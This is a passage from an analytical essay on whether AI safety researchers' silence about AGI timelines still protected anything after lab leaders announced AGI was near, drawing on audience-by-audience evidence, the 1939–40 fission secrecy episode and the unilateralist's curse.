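The harm falls eightfold because the number of people left to alert has fallen from 80 to 10. An essay that reached 20% of them instead of 5% would do four times as much harm in both cases, so the ratio would stay the same. But the harm does not fall to zero. The announcements weakened the case for silence if the leaders alerted a good many people, but voided it only if all 100 decision-makers were already alert, or if the remaining ten were all people whom no essay could reach or who would never act.

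An essay that alerts half a decision-maker on average may matter little by itself, but the researchers' norm covered many essays by many people. In the 2021 exchange, the commenter who disagreed about the horse accepted that one more discussion made no big difference, yet thought that all the discussion together mattered enough to need careful thought. The model supports this view. Twenty essays, each reaching a random 5% of the people not yet alert, would alert about 51 people before the announcements and about 6 after them. Dropping the norm after the announcements would therefore still have alerted more people than a single essay would have before them.

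The last ten decision-makers probably differ from the other ninety, although the eightfold figure also depends on treating them as alike. People who have missed or dismissed several years of headlines about AGI may be unusually hard to reach, and if the essay reaches only 1% of them, it does one-fortieth of the harm it would have done before the announcements. Each new entrant may also do less damage, since one more company in a crowded race may speed it up less than the second company did. On the other hand, the ten might include a government that could spend more than all the companies together. If the average member of that group would do ten times as much damage as the average decision-maker before the announcements, the essay does more harm after them than it would have done before (0.5 × 10 = 5, against 4). The harm therefore depends heavily on who the unalerted people are, as well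 as on how many there are.

The model also simplifies by treating people as either alert or not. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post from 2026, a longtime LessWrong reader describes being "freaked out" in 2022 by Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The reader found the list intellectually convincing but didn't do much about it. Only a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face made the danger feel real. A survey would have counted this person as alert for four years. The post is about fear of AI rather than a wish to build it, but an investor could just as easily believe for years that AGI is coming and not put any money into it.

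If that is common, an essay can do harm by pushing already alert people to act. Suppose that the essay reaches 5% of them too, and raises each one's chance of acting by one percentage point. Before the announcements there are only 20 such people, and counting them raises the expected number who act because of the essay from 0.4 to 0.41. Afterwards there are 90, and counting them raises it from 0.05 to 0.095. The harm then falls about fourfold instead of eightfold, and nearly half of what remains comes from people the argument leaves out.

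Lesser-known speakers did sometimes draw attention after the leaders had spoken. According to Fortune, the rumours that Altman had to calm in January 2025 grew out of teasers posted by OpenAI employees and a post by an AI writer. Those posts excited people by hinting at something new, that AGI might already exist. A researcher who merely repeated Altman's forecast would have had less to offer. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI, it set off far more public discussion than most executives' forecasts had, but Coxon was drawing attention to the danger and to the companies' conduct. As a rough rule, then, lesser-known speakers can't draw the same attention by repeating what the leaders have said, but they can still attract it by saying something different or by being a different kind of person.

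### From "silence protects nothing" to "researchers should speak"

Even if silence protected nothing, it wouldn't follow that researchers should have spoken. If speaking did no harm and no good, they might as well have spent the time on their research. They should have spoken only if doing so would have done enough good to outweigh any remaining drawbacks.

Some of those costs have nothing to do with a race. In 2023 people in the effective altruism movement discussed the risk of a backlash if they warned that AGI was near and it then took longer. One reply was that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years off, AI would be so impressive by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Another participant thought timelines were a poor way to persuade people, because they cause panic and invite quibbles about the forecast instead of attention to the evidence. A researcher could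 accept that the whole audience had already heard the lab leaders' message and still keep quiet about dates, either to avoid a backlash or because dates seemed a poor way to persuade.

If publishing has a benefit, though, the argument doesn't require full saturation. Suppose an essay's benefit would offset the harm done by 0.1 new entrants. Before the announcements, the essay does as much harm as 0.4 entrants, so researchers should keep quiet. After the announcements, the harm falls to 0.05, so they should publish, even though silence would still prevent some harm.

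But that assumes the benefit stays the same while the harm shrinks, and the benefit may shrink too. If an essay does good by alerting people who had not noticed AGI, some of whom then start working on safety or regulation, the announcements leave fewer such people to alert. With the same numbers, the benefit also falls eightfold, from 0.1 to 0.0125. This is still less than the harm of 0.05, so the researchers should stay quiet. The announcements favour speaking only if researchers can do good without being the first to alert people, for instance by changing what already alert people believe about the danger.

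## Which audiences had already been alerted

Bostrom's paper gives a reason to doubt that company leaders had already drawn the attention of everyone who could act on AGI. Bostrom called it a mistake to suppose that discussing an idea can do no further harm once it is public. More discussion can make the idea come to mind more readily when people choose what to work on or fund. He also suggested that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how promising it is. An investor who judges ideas by their buzz will therefore learn a little from each additional speaker, even one who repeats what others have said.

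Bostrom also thought that a vivid description can provoke a reaction in someone who was unmoved by a dry account of the same event. A person who was unmoved by Altman's 2023 post might therefore still respond to a more vivid essay on the same subject.

So publication alone does not use up attention, but other things might have done so by 2023 or 2025. Hearing that AGI may be near is different from taking that possibility into account when making decisions, which is different again from spending money or changing a policy. Spending is the easiest of these to observe, but it can be misleading, because a company may build a language model to sell subscriptions without giving AGI any thought.

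### Rival laboratories

The heads of the leading laboratories already knew about AGI, since most of them had been trying to build it for years. Some newer competitors were started by people from the same small circle, who also already knew that AGI might be worth building. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a rival called xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, left OpenAI in 2024 and started his own company, which was worth $30 billion by March 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article cited by the AI Now Institute, a New York policy institute critical of the industry.

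The researchers such companies hoped to hire were more sceptical. The AI Now Institute cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of them must have heard the company leaders say otherwise, but a respected colleague who told them AGI was near might still have changed where some of them chose to work.

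Chinese companies were further from the conversation in California, and their reaction is easier to date. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, described it in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 annual report. The chapter reports that Chinese commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go. ChatGPT surprised the country's AI industry again in late 2022.

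The first Chinese rivals to ChatGPT were poor. When the search company Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in early 2023, it showed recorded examples instead of a live demonstration. But by late September 2023, according to the brokerage CLSA, China had 40% of the world's large language models and the United States had 50%. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024, and a month later Baidu's chief executive complained that there were "too many" and that they were wasting computing power.

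These figures cover language models, and many of the fifty companies may only have wanted a chatbot. For rival laboratories, though, the difference between wanting a chatbot and wanting AGI may not matter much. If the leaders were right that AGI would come mostly from scale, a company that trains larger and larger models is competing to build AGI, whatever it believes about AGI.

### Investors

In April 2025, members of the effective altruism movement argued online about whether safety advocates spent too much time on AI timelines. One asked why anyone would try to convince the public that timelines were short, since an investor who believed this but didn't fear AI would "rush to invest briefcases full of cash into the AI race".

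One reply came from the corresponding author of a recent paper on AI progress, who had worried about the same thing before publication and did not feel that the fears had come true. The comment does not name the paper, but the commenter was probably Ben West of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, largely in software, and then had 13 AI models attempt them. The best models had even odds of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. This gave investors a very usable forecast, since at the same rate models would reach tasks that take a person a month in fewer than eight further doublings, or about four and a half years.

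The author gave several reasons to think that publication had done little harm. Venture capitalists who came to believe that AI companies would grow their revenue a hundredfold wanted to fund start-ups that build products on other companies' models, because almost no venture firm manages enough money to invest in the big laboratories. The author allowed that funding these start-ups might still shorten timelines, but by a different route. Anyone can buy shares in Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, but the author noticed no rise in their price when the paper came out. The largest investors, such as Masayoshi Son of the Japanese company SoftBank, probably felt that they had better information than an outsider could publish.

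The author admitted that the effect on Nvidia was hard to judge and that the investors who got in touch were probably not typical. Nvidia's price often moves by several per cent in a day for unrelated reasons, so only a large effect would be noticeable. The remark about Son is a guess about his thinking, but it is the most useful part of the comment because the argument against silence depends on the few investors who could pay for a leading laboratory.

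The way the companies raise money gives the guess some support. The AI Now Institute argues that the claim that AGI is close is central to their pitch to investors. If so, the people with the most money heard about AGI from Altman or Amodei in person. The Institute also cites a December 2024 press report that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, had agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. If the report is right, Microsoft had already discussed AGI with OpenAI and did not need a researcher to raise the subject.

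It is harder to tell whether investors in general had noticed, because an AI company's share price can rise on hopes of ordinary profit. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) therefore looked at US government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI. They measured how bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, changed around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

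Yields on long-term bonds fell around the releases, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. Yields fell mainly around releases that coincided with a move to an earlier date. When the forecast moved later, yields changed less, and the change could have been due to chance.

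Interest rates fell in response to the releases, though simple theory predicts a rise. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect it to kill them have no reason to save, so both expectations should push rates up. On the simplest economic model, the average release either lowered investors' forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Either would be a strange response to good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, for instance that the gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe bonds. They cannot tell which explanation is right, but they conclude that investors as a whole take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

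In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Traders may have been thinking about who would own the gains. Thirty or so releases, in years full of other news, may also be too few to support a stable pattern.

If the bond results hold up, they show that enough traders had noticed AI to move one of the largest markets in the world. They do not show that every investor had noticed, because a minority of traders can move a price, and the price would not reveal whether a particular sovereign wealth fund had ever thought about AGI. The main results also pool three years of releases, so they do not show whether investors were already alert in 2023. However, yields seem to have started moving before the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi note that the companies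 had given outside experts early access to at least some of the models. This fits the remark about Son, because investors who hear about a model before it comes out will not learn much from an essay published afterwards.

### Governments

Governments could have known about AGI well before 2023. In 2021 a writer in the effective altruism movement asked why states seemed relaxed about companies openly saying they were building it. The writer expected governments to react if a company announced it was building a private nuclear arsenal, but said the response to AGI had been "crickets". Governments had little excuse for not knowing by then, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014 and both Musk and Bill Gates had talked publicly about the risks of AI. The writer assumed that officials saw the companies' claims as overconfident marketing. A reader added that governments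 had been almost as calm about plans to colonise Mars, replace national currencies and make fusion power cheap, so AGI may have looked like another ambitious promise from the technology industry.

These were outsiders' impressions, and officials may have been more interested in private. Still, the episode suggests that an announcement doesn't necessarily alert the people who hear it. OpenAI published its goal in 2018, and three years later an attentive observer could find almost no official response.

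China's government had noticed AI by 2017. Two months after AlphaGo's victory, the State Council issued a plan for China to lead in AI theory and technology by 2030. The plan aimed for ordinary industrial growth, with a target of a trillion-yuan AI industry, and did not commit China to building AGI. But by early 2023, officials were hearing about AGI from their own experts. Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, reportedly told a political conference that China should go all-in to build AGI before the United States.

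The clearest sign that Americans close to government had noticed AGI came on 19 November 2024. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud computing and data centre companies, and a top-priority defence rating for the supplies they needed. It had held six hearings and heard 59 expert witnesses that year, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

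The recommendation cites no source. A journalist who went through the report's 793 pages found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the lists of recommendations. The USCC's accompanying chapter covers chips, computing power, data and existing models, but gives no evidence that AGI is near or that China is racing to build it. It also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The report therefore doesn't show whether the proposal drew on Altman's statements, a safety researcher's forecast or something else.

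Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, later told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time. Kuiken did not say who "everyone" was, but the phrase describes companies that had been announcing AGI as their goal for nearly two years, and it is the best evidence that their announcements had reached Washington.

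Other people may have helped alert the commission. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the US government would end up running a project to build it. Ivanka Trump shared the essay online, and one commenter on the commission's report thought her sharing it might have mattered more than the report. Nobody has shown that the commissioners read the essay, but it still reached new and well-connected readers more than a year after the leaders of all three companies had said that AGI might be near.

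In the April 2025 exchange about timelines, another participant said that research basing AI forecasts on empirical evidence had already brought AGI to the attention of people in government who would otherwise have been busy with other problems. The participant was defending such research, and so had reason to rate its influence highly. The remark is still compatible with what the METR author said about investors, because a paper containing nothing new to Son can be the first serious thing an official has read about AGI.

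Even in early 2025, awareness of AGI had led to little action on AGI itself. The USCC only advises Congress, which was then mainly occupied with the budget, according to Axios. The AI Now Institute argues that the Biden and Trump administrations had both made themselves the "chief enabler" of American AI companies in a race to AGI. It cites a March 2025 interview with Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, which the *New York Times* headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". If the headline is right, part of the White House had noticed before Biden left office in January 2025. Most of Congress, and every government except those of the United States and China, would still have needed alerting.

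### The public

The public cannot build AGI, so its attention affects the race mainly through what people buy and whom they elect. The evidence about what people believed is mostly impressions. In early 2023 the start-up employees who announced on LessWrong that the race had begun found that others were reliably surprised to hear it. By 2025 the AI Now Institute thought that more of the public seemed to believe AGI was just around the corner. A participant in the April 2025 exchange thought that most people still did not expect very powerful AI within the decade, or had not absorbed the idea. Early in 2026 Amodei said he was surprised by how little the public recognised how close such AI was.

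The AI Now Institute has reason to see the public as too credulous, because it thinks companies exaggerate AGI, while Amodei has reason to see the public as too complacent, because he thinks people underrate it. Their accounts can both be true if millions of people had heard that AGI was coming but few had changed any plans because of it. Counting the people who have heard of ChatGPT would not settle whether the public had been alerted, because someone can use a chatbot every day and think of it as a better search engine. The public could still be roused later, as the response to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 showed.

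### ChatGPT or the announcements?

Most of the sudden changes in attention that can be dated followed a demonstration. AlphaGo won in May 2017, and the Chinese state had a national AI plan by July. ChatGPT came out three months before "Planning for AGI and beyond". Andrews and Farboodi began their sample with ChatGPT's release because it marked a substantial increase in public attention to what AI could do. In early 2023 a member of the effective altruism movement complained that ChatGPT had attracted billions for AI research from people who would otherwise never have looked at the field. Statements without a product had drawn much less attention. OpenAI had been saying since well before 2021 that it wanted to build AGI, yet in 2021 governments still appeared not to mind.

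This fits Bostrom's point about the power of demonstrations. Announcements ask the listener to trust the speaker, but anyone could try ChatGPT.

Still, people can't learn where the technology is going just by using a chatbot. The AI Now Institute writes that "ChatGPT walked so that AGI could run." On its account, companies used the product as proof that large and unexpected advances were close, then presented AGI as the next step. ChatGPT made talk of AGI believable, and people interpreted ChatGPT in light of that talk. Kuiken could only have learned that everyone was heading for AGI because somebody told him or the people he listened to.

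The Institute also blames the people most vocal about existential risk, who it says have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It argues that their warnings have had a "Streisand effect", in which opposing something publicises it, but offers no measurement of this. If it is even partly right, the warnings of 2023 drew attention that ChatGPT and the company leaders had not already drawn, and the case for silence still held.

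If products alerted people more than lab leaders' announcements did, the argument against silence has the cause wrong, but a small correction could fix it. Researchers cannot protect anything by keeping quiet about what everybody has already noticed, whether people noticed because of a chief executive or a chatbot. The case for silence would then have ended in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, before any of the announcements usually cited.

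However, the repaired argument is weaker in one way, because products mainly draw attention to what AI can do today. An official who used ChatGPT to draft letters in 2023 was already aware of AI, but a researcher could still have been the first to persuade them that it might lead to AGI within ten years. Traders may have needed less help from researchers. Bond yields fell mainly around the releases that coincided with earlier forecast dates for general AI, which suggests that traders drew their own conclusions about where the technology was going, although those releases may simply have been more impressive.

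### How much attention was left

The evidence supports a different verdict for each audience:

| Audience | End of 2023 | 2025 | Attention left for another speaker to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratories | Already building larger models | The same, with new entrants from inside the field | Almost none among their leaders, some among researchers they might hire |
| Investors | The largest had probably noticed | Markets reacted to new models, and the largest investors were paying for them | Little among those able to fund a leading laboratory |
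| Governments | Had heard of AGI, with few signs of taking it seriously | A commission and some officials in Washington had noticed, but Congress had not acted | A good deal, especially outside the United States and China |
| The public | Had noticed chatbots | Many had heard that AGI was near, and few seem to have acted on it | A good deal, but with little direct effect on a race |

It was therefore close to true that everyone who could act was already alert among rival laboratories from 2023 and the largest investors by 2025. But the claim was false in 2023 of governments, the audience Karnofsky worried about most, and only partly true of Washington by 2025.

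## Saying that AGI is near versus saying how to build it

A researcher who says only "AGI will probably arrive by 2035" can speed up a race only by drawing attention. The argument against silence assumes that this is true of all talk of timelines. But few people would stop at the date, because someone will ask why 2035, and an honest answer may include a technical idea that nobody has tried. A rival laboratory could learn something from that answer even if it had followed everything Altman, Hassabis and Amodei said.

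A researcher who expects AGI soon may therefore have a predicted date to withhold, as well as the evidence for it and the technical approach they expect to work. They can often share one without the others. For example, METR's finding that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every seven months may change a reader's predicted date, but it doesn't help the reader train a better model. However, if the evidence is an experiment in which a new training method beat the old ones, publishing the evidence also reveals the approach.

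### Two risky cases

In the 2021 LessWrong exchange about Taylor's unwritten post, the commenter who doubted that one more forum post could sway the head of an AI company also said that writing "timelines are short" seemed harmless, at least on LessWrong. They thought that writing "timelines are short because the path to AGI is X" might be harmful, but only if X was an obscure line of research, or if X was well known but not widely accepted and the post gave new concrete evidence or good new arguments for it. Their example of a well-known but doubted idea was the scaling hypothesis, that making models bigger is enough.

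Another participant gave a harmless example of an obscure idea. In about 2014, it occurred to them that a song plotted by frequency is basically an image, so software for altering images might also work on music. The first paper they knew of that did something similar came out in 2018. They couldn't tell whether posting the idea in 2014 would have led to such a paper sooner, because the idea might have been bad or nobody might have acted on it.

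One objection was that a person can give away the path to AGI only if they know it rather precisely, which is not very plausible unless the field is already so close that others will soon find it anyway. The physicist Leo Szilard's case shows how easily someone can guard a method that would not work. In 1934 he patented the nuclear chain reaction and had the British government keep the patent secret. But as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, and Szilard was imagining a different process. He wanted to begin his experiments with iridium, which is 15 elements away from uranium. A spy who stole the patent would have learned that chain reactions were worth thinking about, but not how to start one.

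In January 2025, Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He didn't name an obscure approach or offer new evidence for a familiar one, either of which would have been risky. At most, his claim could end the case for withholding a date for AGI, though he didn't give one.

Altman may have given away a little more than that. In a separate LessWrong argument about secrecy, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity observed that a strategy implies technical facts. The US government, for example, justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, although the sums plainly didn't work. According to the commenter, Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready. A rival who knew that OpenAI had spent years on ever larger models, and then on models that reason at length, could have taken Altman's confidence as a reason to do the same.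 But the Americans had no secret use for the Shuttle, and Altman's readers had no way to check whether there was a real secret behind his confidence.

### What physicists kept back after 1939

In 1939, physicists had to decide whether publishing one finding made it pointless to withhold the next. Weart (1976) reconstructed the episode in *Scientists with a secret* from their papers and from interviews.

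In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might be used in a power station or a bomb. Szilard, by then an unemployed refugee in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep quiet about any such neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who was working on fission in Paris, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

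Fermi, who had reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's own papers, now felt that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because Joliot's group had shown that fission released neutrons but not how many, and a chain reaction depended on the number. Szilard and his friends kept recruiting, and at the end of March they cabled Paris and Britain to ask physicists there to delay publication too. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

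Joliot's team replied in early April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already told the press about neutron experiments in Washington. The team had misunderstood the news. The Washington group had found only neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, too few to keep a chain reaction going. Joliot had other reasons for publishing, including a belief in open science and a fear that competitors would publish first. Still, he gave up on keeping the secret partly because he wrongly thought a press release had disclosed it.

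On 22 April his group published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and both governments, now aware of the general idea, began funding official research.

Szilard carried on anyway. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient candidate, and the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was very low. When Szilard suggested withholding the figure, Fermi lost his temper. But he kept it secret after George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw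 the Columbia group, asked him to.

Szilard also withheld a paper on how a reactor could work, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Weart writes that Turner had unknowingly described the easiest way to make an atomic bomb. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission. Other scientists protested, and within weeks Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had journal editors sending him every American paper on fission for approval.

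The comparison with AGI is rough because the physicists of 1939 weren't forecasting dates. The neutron count is the closest match to evidence that AGI is near, since it made a chain reaction believable without telling anyone how to build a reactor. The figure for carbon was part of how to build one. If Columbia had followed Fermi's reasoning in 1940 as it had in 1939, it would have published the carbon figure because the neutron count was already public.

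### Did the graphite secret matter?

In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, tested graphite made by the German company Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to be a useful moderator. The German programme committed to heavy water instead, never got enough of it, and never built a working reactor. Weart thought that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi had published.

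Other historians think Bothe's mistake made much less difference. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the mistake to small amounts of boron and cadmium in the Siemens graphite, both of which absorb neutrons strongly. Hanle told Army Ordnance, the military office in charge, but it chose heavy water because purer graphite looked too expensive and a plant in occupied Norway could make heavy water. On Walker's account, the story of Bothe's fatal error came largely from Werner Heisenberg, the programme's most famous physicist, who told it after the war, when he knew that the Americans had succeeded with graphite.

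*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reworked the wartime measurements with modern data. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, a unit of area that represents how likely a nucleus is to capture a passing neutron.

| Source of the figure for pure carbon | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's theoretical estimate, December 1939 | 3.0 |
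| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Bothe, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| American repeat, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value used by Park and colleagues | 3.15 |

Physicists in both countries had relied on the same wrong figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption results wrong by about a fifth. Fermi's value was nearly right, but Park and colleagues think he got it by luck, because impurities in his commercial graphite should have made the result higher. Heisenberg already had the same number on paper, so publishing Fermi's figure would only have confirmed it. Still, confirmation from Fermi might well have led Bothe to look harder for impurities.

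But they would still have needed purer graphite. The Siemens product contained more boron than any graphite the Americans considered, and a reactor made from it would have been impractically large. American graphite was itself barely good enough until the winter of 1941–42, when physicists learned that a refinery in Pennsylvania produced exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry urgently needed coke of any kind.

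On Germany, Walker and Park and colleagues have the stronger case, since the Army knew about the impurities when it made its choice. They say less about everyone else. Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously as a moderator, according to Weart, and the British thought it an unlikely choice. Pegram had to decide in 1940, when he could hardly have known how much coke Germany would have in 1942. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Grace, concludes that Szilard's secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. They may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

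So it was reasonable to keep Fermi's carbon figure secret after the neutron count was public, even if Germany, short of pure graphite, could have done little with it. A company without enough chips would likewise struggle to use even a complete recipe for AGI. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, made a related point in a letter that Wellerstein quotes. He told President Truman in September 1945 that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in the details of construction and in the manufacturing processes.

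### Giving a date without the reasons

It may be impossible in practice to publish a date for AGI without revealing how it might be built. A date alone won't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust the forecaster, and the obvious way to earn trust is to explain the reasoning. One participant in the 2021 exchange thought that people who didn't want to justify their timelines in public might hesitate to mention them at all. So researchers who worried only about revealing how to build AGI could also end up silent about when they expected it, without anyone having decided that dates were dangerous.

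In the LessWrong argument about secrecy, the MIRI employee worried that announcing a forecast based on two technologies fitting together neatly might prompt someone to combine them. Another participant suggested that the forecaster could publish a probability for each date and say what share of it rested on technical views they would not reveal. The rest would come from base rates and other general considerations, which they could explain in full.

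Suppose a forecaster gives 60% of the weight to a secret technical argument and 40% to base rates. The base rates alone suggest a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, and the forecaster's overall estimate is 44%. If the forecaster publishes all this, readers can work out that the secret argument alone implies a 60% chance, because 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. They then know that someone who has seen the argument finds it convincing, even though they don't know what it is. Bostrom warned that people tend to value an idea more when they notice someone hiding it, so the forecaster might do better to publish only the 44%. That reveals less, but it also persuades fewer people.

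A participant in the same argument proposed that a researcher who thinks an idea is too dangerous to share could show it to a third person whom both sides trust, who would report how dangerous it was. Grace has suggested an institutional version for AI, in which a journal would verify a result, record who found it first, and announce that it exists without printing the details. She modelled this on Szilard's scheme, which had physicists send their papers to journals as usual while the editors delayed printing. Szilard saw that this would be hard on young physicists who had not yet made their names and proposed paying them extra, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing.

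Withholding the reasons also harms safety research. The participant who suggested the split forecast was sceptical of reasoning that had never been criticised in public. Safety researchers who keep their arguments private are more likely to be wrong about timelines, and so to work on the wrong problems. They also waste time rediscovering one another's arguments, and they look less credible to other scientists. The same participant added that it is less dangerous to publish an argument that is probably mistaken, since a route that doesn't work helps nobody build AGI. They saw no strong reason to think that safety researchers could predict the path to human-level AI better than thoughtful machine learning researchers. The MIRI employee mostly agreed. If both were right, few researchers had a route worth hiding, and most could have explained their dates without much risk.

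### How much of the route was still unpublished by 2025

Altman and Legg had both publicly outlined the broad approach in 2023, but most of the AI researchers surveyed in March 2025 still doubted that scale was enough. Scaling therefore still fitted the 2021 commenter's description of a well-known but doubted route, and strong new evidence for it could have changed some researchers' minds. Such evidence would have made less difference to the largest companies, which were already spending heavily on scale.

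Legg and Amodei had both withheld the details of how to build AGI. The companies had commercial reasons to protect this information, and announcing that AGI was near didn't change those reasons. Safety researchers outside the companies usually didn't know these details, and those inside had employers who wanted them kept secret anyway. So most researchers who wanted to avoid revealing how to build AGI could only withhold their own ideas and experiments.

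One writer in the effective altruism movement would withhold much more, arguing that nearly all ideas about AI should stay among trusted safety researchers. This included ideas already in circulation, because the writer saw no reason to spread an idea even slightly further just because it had mostly spread already. The writer accepted that this would make safety research harder. For familiar ideas, that harm seems to outweigh the benefit, since the companies can read about them anywhere and safety researchers need to discuss them.

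The case for withholding is much stronger for an original idea that fills a known gap. Legg, for example, thought language models lacked episodic memory. Suppose a safety researcher had thought of a promising way to add it. In 2015 few organisations would have had the money or the interest to test it on a large model. By 2025 several companies had both, so the researcher had more reason to keep the idea quiet after the lab leaders' announcements than before.

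## What silence is worth once one party has spoken

Ten researchers who agree not to say that AGI is near can keep the idea from spreading only if all ten stay quiet. If one of them writes a widely read essay, the public learns most of what it would have learned from essays by all ten. The value of each person's silence therefore depends on the least restrained person who could speak. After 2023, the least restrained people with a view on AGI ran the companies trying to build it.

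### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

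Nobody in such a group has to be selfish. Each member estimates how much good the step would do, and some estimates come out too high. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* members has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty people it is 88%. The group usually errs even though each member is right nine times out of ten. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

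The formula treats the members' errors as independent. Safety researchers read the same forums and go to the same conferences, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If all ten always erred together, the chance would fall to 10%. The formula also applies only when disclosure is harmful. If disclosure is beneficial, a larger group makes it more likely that somebody will disclose.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. People who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. For ten people together to be as cautious as one, each would have to cut their own chance of wrongly speaking from 10% to about 1%. They could discuss the matter, vote and abide by the result, or, if they couldn't vote, imagine how a vote would go. Members may still think their colleagues are wrong, so long as they "comply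 in action, defy in thought". Discussion is awkward when the dispute is about sharing information, because it may spread that information.

Members can also ask what other people's silence implies. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a LessWrong post, starts from the fact that one person's choice matters only if nobody else speaks. Suppose ten people are each 75% likely to judge correctly whether speaking is good, and that it was as likely to be good as bad to begin with. If one person favours speaking and the other nine have judged against it, the chance that the one is right is about 1 in 6,600, so that person should keep quiet.

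But the other nine may have reasoned the same way, in which case their silence is not evidence of what they think. The post's solution is for people who favour speaking to do so only some of the time, about 15% in a group of fifteen. On those assumptions, if speaking is harmful, somebody speaks about 43% of the time, compared with nearly 99% if everyone acts on their own opinion.

### Did the principle still apply after the companies spoke?

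The principle of conformity is meant for people acting out of concern for the common good. Altman and Amodei would say this describes them, but they also stood to profit from what they said, and neither had agreed to keep quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar outsider among five nations that could each cool the planet alone. Four agree to vote on whether to do it and to accept the result, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead regardless. There is a case for excluding the fifth from the vote, since it has given up none of its freedom to act. By the same reasoning, safety researchers deciding whether to publish could disregard the companies' opinion of publishing. They would still have to consider what the companies had already done, just as the other four nations could only vote on further cooling once the fifth had acted.

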